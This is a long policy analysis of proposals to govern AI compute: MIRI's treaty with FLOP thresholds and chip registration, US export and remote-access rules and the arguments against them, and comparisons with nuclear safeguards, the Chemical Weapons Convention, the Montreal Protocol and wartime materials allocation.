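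The treaty would ban training runs above a low limit on computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, exceeded it, taking about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the limit would cost about a million dollars. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, would reach the limit in under six minutes at peak speed. The treaty would therefore stop all new frontier models and many less capable ones.

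MIRI's team would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can measure that until a model exists. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, so the team proposes limiting that instead. It set the limit well below the frontier partly because it imagines the treaty taking effect one or two years later, when better methods would produce more capable models with the same compute. The team calls the limit a gamble because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would require.

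#### Registering and moving the chips

A limit on training would achieve little if developers had chips that inspectors didn't know about. The treaty therefore covers any cluster of linked chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power. Within 120 days, each country would have to find all such clusters, register the location, type and number of their chips, and bring them into declared sites open to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them over a network. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

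Scher and colleagues chose 16 to fit the limits on training. They assume that the chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed:

- 16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second
- 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or about a week
- 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

The owner of 16 unregistered H100s could train small models but would need two years to train one large enough to be banned. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would have to register. The US limit on remote access starts at about 758 H100s.

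#### New chips and new research

Inspectors would track new chips from the manufacture of their memory and logic dies to their installation at a declared site. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell chips to each other fairly freely, but countries outside the treaty would normally get none, which would give them a reason to join. The council could also cap annual production so that no member could build up a large stock and then leave.

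Inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips at the declared sites for forbidden training, though the methods for checking this are still immature. If the inspectors could not be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

The treaty would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. The treaty would therefore ban or supervise work on better training methods for general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, and faster AI chips. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis could continue.

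States would check compliance by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, although the main AI conferences draw some 70,000 people. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that the ceiling would fail without such restrictions.

They expect that the halt might have to last decades. They also concede that the world would lose useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that governments could abuse their new powers to track chips and people. Members would use diplomacy and sanctions against violators, and Barnett thinks extreme cases might call for military force.

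### How high to set the ceiling

Other proposals would allow much larger models. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil recommended the same 10^24 FLOP in *Taking control* (2023), describing it as around the size of ChatGPT. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, then put forward a treaty of his own. By 2025 he and other colleagues had moved the ban a thousand times higher in *A Narrow Path*, a plan meant to hold off extinction from AI for at least 20 years. The physicist Anthony Aguirre chose the same figure in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare these limits with those of Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*:

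| Proposal | Ban on training above | Oversight of training from | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP per second, licence from 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP per second, oversight from 10^18 |

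The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is doubtful because they mention 10^25 only as a threshold that regulatory proposals often cite and that would trigger closer scrutiny. A speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second is equivalent to about 50,500 H100s at peak 8-bit speed, and 10^19 to about 5,050. Aguirre's speed limit applies to running a model as well as to training one.

MIRI and Aguirre disagree partly because they want to prevent different things. MIRI wants to keep new models below the 2025 frontier in case the danger is near. Aguirre would prohibit superintelligence and full artificial general intelligence, but would allow supervised systems that rival human experts.

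Any fixed limit will also become too high as training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts revise the limit whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best.

### Three tasks for any ceiling

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks. Governments must stop anyone from acquiring new chips outside the system, find the capacity already hidden from it, and prevent misuse at the sites they monitor. Most of the eight proposals they compared concentrate on preventing misuse at monitored sites. They found no measures for detecting hidden sites in Aguirre's plan or in the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which Koopmanschap co-wrote.

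They expect controlling the acquisition of AI chips to be manageable, because so few companies make the chips and their essential parts. If governments succeeded, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Inspectors who don't trust their instruments at a monitored site can have its power cut as a crude fallback, but they can't do that at a site nobody has found. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that searchers would find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners made no effort to hide them, and would do much worse with smaller ones.

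A strict ceiling is much harder to enforce than a loose one. At half their peak speed, 10,000 hidden H100s would pass MIRI's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, but would need more than three years to reach 10^27. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could pass the lower limit in under twelve days. MIRI's team concedes that clusters as small as 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably, and says it gave ease of monitoring little weight when it chose its limits. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles, so difficulties may appear sooner than their figures suggest.

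### Thresholds in existing law

Existing laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers of models above that threshold must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and the largest companies have further duties.

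Neither law forbids anyone to train a model of any size. A developer that crossed the EU threshold would have more paperwork and testing, whereas the MIRI treaty would ban training above a tenth of that compute. Both laws require companies to estimate the compute used to train their models, and a ban would need such estimates too. But the laws rely largely on the developer's own count and don't create a register of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the European Commission can update its threshold without full approval from the Parliament, which would help if training methods improved quickly.

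### Calls to slow down

Public support for slowing AI is broader than support for a compute limit. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement sets no compute limit, but Scher and colleagues present their treaty as one way to implement the ban.

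In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) describes its three proposals: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. As ANI describes them, none of the proposals is a limit on compute, though companies that agreed on a pace might choose to measure it by compute.

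### Would rivals accept inspection?

The main political objection to a ceiling is that the United States and China would have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres. Under the MIRI treaty, those inspectors would see code and data that companies guard closely. Either government might also have AI chips at military sites that it won't open to anyone. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections today.

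He and his colleagues reply with examples from the Cold War. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive checks on their nuclear weapons despite deep distrust, with hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Abecassis, another co-author of the MIRI treaty, points to former enemies that formed defensive coalitions against an urgent shared threat. For sensitive sites, the MIRI treaty would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could take part without signing, as it already does with international nuclear inspections.

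These precedents offer only partial support. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors weigh and scan vehicles leaving a former missile plant, but not enter the plant. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checks from outside would give only some clues about what a data centre was doing. Inspectors allowed inside could learn valuable secrets, such as training methods. The treaty they propose forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices, but inspectors would still remember what they had read.

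Both camps have suggested ways to start without full inspection. Scher and colleagues would have countries begin by exchanging information and build towards the complete treaty as trust grew. In one scenario from Aguirre, the United States would first halt its own training runs above 10^27 FLOP and press other countries to follow, warning that it might resume if they refused. If Scher and colleagues' estimate is right, the United States would have about six months to persuade China before a Chinese company caught up.

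## The case against controlling the supply

Critics of supply controls include chip sellers, lawyers, Chinese academics and researchers worried about surveillance, but few of them reject every control. For example, a lawyer who doubts that BIS has the authority to regulate cloud services may accept a ban on shipping chips to China, and a chipmaker that wants Chinese customers may not object to safety rules for very large models.

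### Lost sales and foreign rivals

The commercial argument is that buyers who can't get American chips will buy from a rival, and the money will help that rival improve. Software adds to the effect because developers write programs for the chips they have, and every program written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, makes it harder for its owner to switch to another brand.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a mild version of this case to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said the United States does best when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". But he also said it should get the best chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country, so he was not asking for free trade in chips.

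Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) warn that tougher limits would hurt American companies and speed up China's work on its own chips. Global Times is a state-run newspaper, and China would gain if Washington believed the warning. But some American supporters of controls concede part of the argument. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepts that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains. China is putting nearly $100 billion into its chip industry through a state fund, and even close US allies have called for computing power from non-American suppliers.

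The H200 licences provide the best reply to the argument that chip sales keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. If that were true, the licences should have weakened China's drive to make its own chips, but Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found no sign of this. Beijing was reportedly approving imports selectively, sometimes on condition that the buyer also took a minimum share of Chinese chips, and had warned companies against buying foreign chips they did not strictly need. Tang and Tran expect imported H200s to be a stopgap while Chinese factories expand, so the United States would gain little lasting influence. The sales would still give China a lot of computing power. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make in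 2026.

Tang and Tran also give the sceptics a better argument than lost revenue. Each new inspection or reporting duty makes foreign governments worry about American spying, which gives them more reason to build their own supply. American leverage lasts only as long as those governments need American chips, and heavy monitoring may shorten that time.

The revenue argument is weak at present. Because packaging and memory are in short supply, Nvidia can probably sell elsewhere most of what it can't sell in China. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* cites a company statement from August that put its revenue from Chinese data centres near zero, so a stricter ban on direct sales would cost Nvidia little current revenue. The larger risk is that it won't win those customers back when chips are plentiful.

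The argument is stronger for countries other than China. Egan wants the United States to supply partners with computing power below the frontier, while it and its closest allies keep the largest training runs for themselves. But she criticised the H200 policy as too generous to China. Under her approach too, the United States loses when a buyer in Brazil turns to Huawei because a licence takes too long.

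Nvidia has moved towards its critics. In July it warned that the proposed limits on shipments to South-East Asia could have "a material impact on our business", but on 30 November it announced that it would carry out the new remote-access rules and support a law to authorise them (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). Congress was then investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore customer, had diverted Nvidia chips to China, so Nvidia may have been responding to pressure rather than changing its mind about markets. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

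The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March. It called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", although Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays a congressman's account that Nvidia had told him they were feasible.

### Compute as a measure of ability

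The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. If she is right, a limit on compute will catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering review of such proposals, Ansari (2026) doubts three assumptions behind the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP: that training compute can be reliably measured or reported, that the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will continue to do so. None of the regulators he examined can independently check developers' figures.

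Distillation can make even a truthfully reported compute figure misleading. A developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one and gets similar ability with a fraction of the compute. The developer's figure leaves out the much larger amount of compute used for the first model. Many people believe that the Chinese company DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how in some such way for its R1 model, which Egan says roughly matched OpenAI's o1 a little more than four months after o1 came out.

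A fixed threshold becomes too high as training methods improve, but it can also become too low as developers use more compute. More models exceed it each year, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. That would exempt more ordinary models, but also more of the capable ones. MIRI's treaty sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP, which covers more of the capable models but also more ordinary ones.

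Britain's AI Security Institute avoids the difficulty by testing models directly before release, but it depends on companies agreeing to take part. It also can't test a model that doesn't yet exist, which is MIRI's reason for counting compute.

Egan disputes the broader claim that DeepSeek made chips unimportant. She argues that repeating an advance costs less than making it first, and that developers still need more and more compute to advance the frontier, as well as compute to run experiments and serve users. She quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said that money had never held his company back and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

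Her reply works better for export controls than for thresholds. A country with ten times the chips can try more ideas and run more copies of a model, even if the compute used to train any single model is a poor guide to its dangers. A threshold is applied to each model separately, so it needs compute to be a reliable guide to the dangers of each one.

### Authority over computing services

The lawyers doubt the November rule because BIS held for years that renting out computing power is not an export. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014. BIS likewise held that a foreigner who used a program on an American server, without being able to download it, had not received an export.

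When BIS claimed that its 2023 rule had already barred some rentals, National Law Review's lawyers mocked this as a retroactive ban. The agency calls the new rule a logical extension of the old ones, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A Chinese company that trains a model remotely on rented chips gets much the same benefit as one that owns them. That is a persuasive policy argument, but it doesn't show that the statute covers rentals.

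The rule also works by attaching conditions to exported hardware, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted thought it "quite doable" to limit who uses American chips in overseas data centres, but saw harder legal questions over foreign customers of data centres inside the United States. A ceiling on American companies would need a different legal basis, because export law does not cover a model trained in the United States on chips bought there.

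Congress could remove most of these doubts by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The objection is therefore serious for companies facing penalties now, but it is not a reason to think controls are unwise.

### Power over those who need chips

A licensing system gives whoever runs it influence over every company and country that wants a licence. Yao Xu and Li Chenyao develop this objection in Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Their main example is a draft BIS rule that leaked in March 2026. It would have applied worldwide and sorted projects by size, measured in Nvidia's GB300 chips:

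- Buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips could have qualified for an exemption, probably after proving who owned them and where their money came from.
- Buyers of more than that would probably have needed approval before applying for a licence. Yao and Li expected them to have to disclose their customers, their business model and even the design of their AI models.
- For projects above 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI.

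The last condition worries Yao and Li most because it is unrelated to where the chips go. Countries wanting their own frontier data centres would have had to send capital to the United States, which was already in the lead. Yao and Li also expected American officials to claim a right to enter foreign data centres and read their operating logs. They cite the British company Nscale to show that the rule would have brought sites across Europe under American scrutiny. Nscale planned to supply Microsoft with capacity from 200,000 of these chips.

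The administration withdrew the draft within days, and a White House official said it did not reflect the president's views. The draft is therefore evidence of what some officials wanted, not of American policy. But the objection also has support in Washington. Saif Khan, a security official under President Biden, agreed that the draft might limit the spread of the technology, but he called its licence requirements too broad and said they raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies.

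The Gulf states have already made bargains of this kind. Yao and Li report that the United Arab Emirates removed Huawei equipment and promised about $1.4 trillion of investment in American energy and AI projects over ten years. In return, Egan writes, it got a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Few countries could offer as much, and Yao and Li fear that poorer ones will fall further behind.

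Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Malaysia would then have its own record of the chips on its soil rather than depend on Washington's.

Official discretion also invites lobbying at home. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether donations by Huang and Nvidia to causes linked to President Trump explained why his administration had not stopped chips from reaching China. Her remedy is a law that leaves officials less choice, but a sceptic who shares her suspicion could conclude that nobody should hold the power at all.

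That would not spread computing power evenly, though. The few American companies that own most of the world's AI compute already decide who may rent it. Egan proposes reassuring partner countries with technical safeguards for their data, joint security standards and access to useful AI applications. These might make partners more comfortable depending on the United States, but it would still decide how much compute each of them got. MIRI's treaty has a similar problem, since only the United States and China would hold vetoes on its executive council.

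### What monitoring exposes

A regulator who counts large rentals must expect customers to split them up. Tang and Tran report their experts' calculation that if a developer could divide a job among ten clusters, officials would have to lower the monitoring threshold to about a tenth of the size they wanted to control. To catch a run of 10^26 FLOP, they would have to monitor runs of 10^25 FLOP.

Cloud companies would also have to work out which small customers were really one large one. They might compare when customers were active, how those customers paid and how they coordinated their work. Most of the customers under scrutiny would be university researchers, start-ups and ordinary businesses doing nothing wrong. Tang and Tran want rules on what data cloud companies collect, how long they keep it and who sees it.

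Some experts thought the danger was small because typical research uses a tiny fraction of the compute that a frontier model needs, so even a much lower threshold could leave most users unaffected. That argument holds for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but hardly for MIRI's threshold, which would require approval for runs a thousand times smaller.

A chip's location reveals much less than what the chip is doing. Early location systems are accurate only to within a few hundred miles, which is enough to suggest a country but could cast suspicion on an honest owner near a border. Nvidia has said its own location software can't switch a chip off. Mechanisms that count or stop a chip's operations carry greater security risks. Ansari describes a design in which a separate guard processor would monitor all the chip's instructions and data, and warns that this processor would be a single point of failure.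 An attacker who controlled it might be able to read or stop a customer's work.

### The facts in dispute

No measurement can settle how much power Washington should have over other countries' data centres. But the people who want to choose who gets chips, those who want a ceiling and those who would leave the supply alone also disagree about several matters of fact:

- Can governments find the chips and data centres that already exist? A strict ceiling depends on it, while an export control can begin with the next sale.
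- Can anyone follow a chip after it is sold? If not, a licence controls only the first buyer.
- Can a regulator meter, slow or stop chips in use? Without that, inspectors have little choice between trusting an operator and cutting off the power.
- Can governments ration data-centre capacity, or will operators generate their own electricity and move abroad?
- Does less compute mean less capability, and for how long? If better methods soon make up the difference, both export controls and ceilings buy only a little time.
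- Can developers keep model weights from being stolen, and can governments stop their release? If not, others can skip the training run that the controls were meant to prevent.

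## Whether controls made for other dual-use goods fit computing

Supporters and critics of controls on computing power both cite the results of earlier government limits on dangerous goods with civilian uses. Supporters usually start with nuclear material. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that drew lessons from the nuclear case. Critics reply that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy, is harder to detect and depends heavily on private companies. Hatz argues that the comparison can help even where a nuclear policy would fail for AI, because it is useful to learn that the policy would fail.

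Hatz's main cautionary case is the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers see a similar shared interest. If they are right, good inspection methods won't be enough to produce a ceiling on compute.

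### How nuclear accountancy works

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors check the declarations by measuring the material, sealing containers and leaving cameras running between visits. If a plant received 100 kilograms of uranium, shipped 60 and now holds 38, the operator must explain the missing two.

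The IAEA plans its checks around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency estimates how long it would take to turn each material into bomb parts: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors need to visit more often when that time is short. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

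The IAEA uses a threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium partly to limit inspection costs. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms. If the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is already short of funds.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that no state had acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that none had tried to take a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under full inspection. But Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built secret plants, which the original inspections were not designed to find. Since 1997 states have been able to sign an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit many more places, often at 24 hours'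 notice. The agency still depends on national intelligence services for tips about where to look.

Accountancy also stops working when inspectors lose access. Before June 2025 they visited Iranian sites almost daily and knew that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent:

- 440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

Israel and the United States then bombed the nuclear sites, and Iran shut inspectors out of most of them. By November 2026 the IAEA could not locate the stock or rule out that Iran had diverted some of it, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA cannot enter the sites without Iran's consent. Its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Inspectors have still seen little beyond one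 power station.

The Business Times adds that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and that Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. A government asked to register its data centres might reasonably fear that the register would become a target list. Baker thought in 2023 that states could tolerate this risk, because nearly all had disclosed their civilian nuclear sites. His argument is weaker now, although a register would reveal little about the largest data centres, which anyone can see in satellite images.

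### Chips compared with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare making chips to mining uranium, and training a model to enriching it. Each process is slow and expensive, and its product can be useful or dangerous. They admit that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, because it does the processing and is not used up.

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material in one respect. They come in whole units that can carry serial numbers, so inspectors don't have to estimate how much powder is stuck in a pipe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests checking unique identifiers and comparing a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. If a server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, 10,000 H100s draw about 12.8 megawatts. Hiding another 3,250 in the same building would raise that by about a third,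 which would be hard to explain.

But a complete count doesn't show what the chips have been used for. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors can tell from uranium itself whether it has been enriched, but would find no physical trace at a data centre that distinguishes a permitted computation from a banned one. An operator could therefore break a treaty while keeping every chip at its declared location. Chips also give off no radiation, so the detectors that catch nuclear material at ports would miss them.

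*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that relies on counting chips. Members would not export large quantities of the best chips to a country until an international AI agency had found that it complied with safeguards. They would also track the chips on their own territory. Such a treaty would have fewer suppliers to watch than the nuclear treaty. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control, while some steps in chipmaking have only one firm.

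Baker estimates that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less, if the rules covered only large-scale AI development in data centres. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 at over 1,400 facilities, or about ten days per facility. Baker's estimate assumes that chips will contain mechanisms to show what they have computed without exposing the owner's secrets. Ansari judges that the main designs for these mechanisms still need research.

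### A significant quantity for compute

To copy the IAEA's method, inspectors would need to know how many missing chips should alarm them. That depends on the size of the training run they want to catch and how long the cheat has to finish it:

- chips needed = training compute ÷ (operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds)

Suppose the cheat has H100s and trains with 16-bit numbers, at which the chip's peak is about 989 trillion operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. In a large run chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of the peak. Over 90 days:

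- 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP per chip
- 10^25 ÷ (3.08 × 10^21) ≈ 3,250 chips
- 10^26 ÷ (3.08 × 10^21) ≈ 32,500 chips

With more time, fewer chips are enough:

| Training run | H100s needed in 30 days | In 90 days | In one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (ban in the MIRI treaty) | 9​75 | 325 | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 9,750 | 3,250 | 800 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California threshold) | 97,500 | 32,500 | 8,000 |

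This gives inspectors a reason to visit often. If they come every 90 days, someone could remove 3,250 chips just after a visit and finish a run of 10^25 FLOP before the next one. If they come every 30 days, the same run would take 9,750 chips, and a gap that large is easier to notice. The operator could also put the chips back in their racks before the inspectors returned and keep the weights.

Faster chips reduce the number needed to train a 10^25 FLOP model. A B200 has about 2.3 times the performance of an H100, so about 1,430 B200s could replace 3,250 H100s. If the developer also doubled the speed by training with 8-bit numbers, about 715 would be enough. Better training methods reduce the number too. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, matching today's 10^25 FLOP model would take only about 1,080 H100s next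 year. A figure for compute would therefore need revising every year, whereas the IAEA still bases its inspections on uranium figures from 1980.

Negotiators would also have to agree on the assumptions. MIRI's team assumed a speed 2.5 times the one used here, at which 16 unregistered H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years rather than five.

The US limit on remote access, 758 H100s, is well below the 90-day significant quantity for 10^25 FLOP, which is the number of chips needed to finish a run of that size in 90 days. With 758 H100s, the run would take almost 13 months. A limit that low makes sense if officials also worry about several sites working together or about Chinese companies running finished models, neither of which the calculation covers. The calculation also doesn't show how much computing is dangerous, and there is no figure for AI like the rough one physics gives for the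 plutonium a bomb needs.

### Lists of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use, and a member may hold no more than one tonne in total. Schedule 2 covers weapons ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those it uses in bulk. Companies declare what they make or handle above set amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit a selection of plants.

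Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. But Syria used sarin and chlorine after joining in 2013, and chlorine is not on the convention's lists of controlled chemicals because it has so many ordinary uses. The convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a member would be embarrassed if inspectors failed to confirm its accusation.

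Ansari reports that Al Ramiah and colleagues see the control of chemical weapon ingredients as a strong analogy for compute. High-bandwidth memory fits the analogy well because it is harmless by itself but essential to AI chips. But lists of controlled items go out of date. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to its lists only after the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England. Similarly, BIS rewrote its rules after Nvidia designed chips to fit just under their limits. The convention partly solves this problem by banning any toxic chemical meant for use as a weapon, listed or not. A similar ban on dangerous uses of chips would be hard to enforce, because a rack of servers looks the same whatever it is running.

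### Quotas for gases that damage the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was designed to end the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Each country has a shrinking limit on consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The protocol weights each gas by the damage it does to the ozone layer, as H100-equivalents weight chips by speed. Importers and exporters need licences, a rule that members added in 1997 to fight smuggling. Rich countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to other chemicals, and members restrict trade with countries that haven't joined.

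The Montreal Protocol has ended nearly all production of the gases it covers, and every country in the United Nations has joined. It had two advantages that controls on compute would lack. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, so they had less reason to resist, whereas AI developers know of no substitute for compute. Scientists could also check compliance by sampling the air, whereas training a model leaves nothing in the air to sample. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

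Quotas would also work differently for chips than for CFCs. CFCs leak away, so a country that stops buying them soon runs low. Because chips last longer, a limit on annual purchases would let a country's computing power keep growing until its chips wore out as fast as new ones arrived. The AI Diffusion Rule's three-year quotas and MIRI's register of existing chips were both ways of dealing with this.

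### Allocation in war and emergency

Early in the Second World War, the US government gave urgent military orders a priority rating. Officials gave out so many top ratings that a rating no longer guaranteed steel. In 1943 the War Production Board replaced this system with the Controlled Materials Plan, which covered only steel, copper and aluminium. Every quarter, the armed services and other agencies stated how much metal they needed. The board compared the total with expected supply and gave each agency a share. The agencies divided their shares among contractors, who passed part of them on to subcontractors.

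The plan worked well enough that the government revived it during the Korean War. By rationing three metals, officials could steer the production of thousands of weapons without approving each one. AI hardware depends in a similar way on high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and 3-nanometre logic. But in 1943 the government was buying most of what the factories made and could cancel its own orders. Today most of the buyers are private, and the main factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, outside the US government's direct authority.

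The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a lighter method. A US company that receives a "rated" order must generally accept it and fill it before unrated ones, and orders rated DX come before those rated DO. BIS runs this system for most industrial goods. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes using the act to make Nvidia prioritise a defence contract for chips with built-in verification. A priority order can get one buyer its chips sooner, but it does little to slow AI as a whole because it doesn't reduce the number of chips made.

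### Matching methods to inputs

| Good | Producers | Ease of counting | Does use consume it? | How fast it dates | Can it be copied? | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Few enrichment and reprocessing plants | High at declared sites | Yes, as reactor fuel | Hardly at all | No | Most uranium, little weapons-grade material |
| Listed chemicals | Thousands of plants | Medium | Yes | Slowly | No, but the recipe can | Nearly all of Schedules 2 and 3 |
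| CFCs | Few large companies | High in bulk | Yes, when the gas escapes | When substitutes arrive | No | Nearly all |
| Wartime metals | Few for aluminium, more for steel | High | Yes, mostly | Hardly at all | No | Low in wartime |
| AI chips | One or a few firms at key steps | High once located | No | Within years | No | Nearly all |
| Data-centre capacity | Few large owners, many small | High for power, lower for computing | An unused hour is lost | Chips within years, buildings slowly | No | Nearly all |
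| Model weights | Tens of organisations at the frontier | Low | No | Within months or years | Yes, at almost no cost | Nearly all |

Nuclear-style accounting and trade licences like those of the Montreal Protocol fit chips best. Accounts could show a treaty body how many chips each country had, and licences could record each transfer across a border. In a shortage, the governments of supplier countries could also ration memory or chip packaging, as governments have rationed goods in wartime. That would require cooperation between the United States, South Korea and Taiwan.

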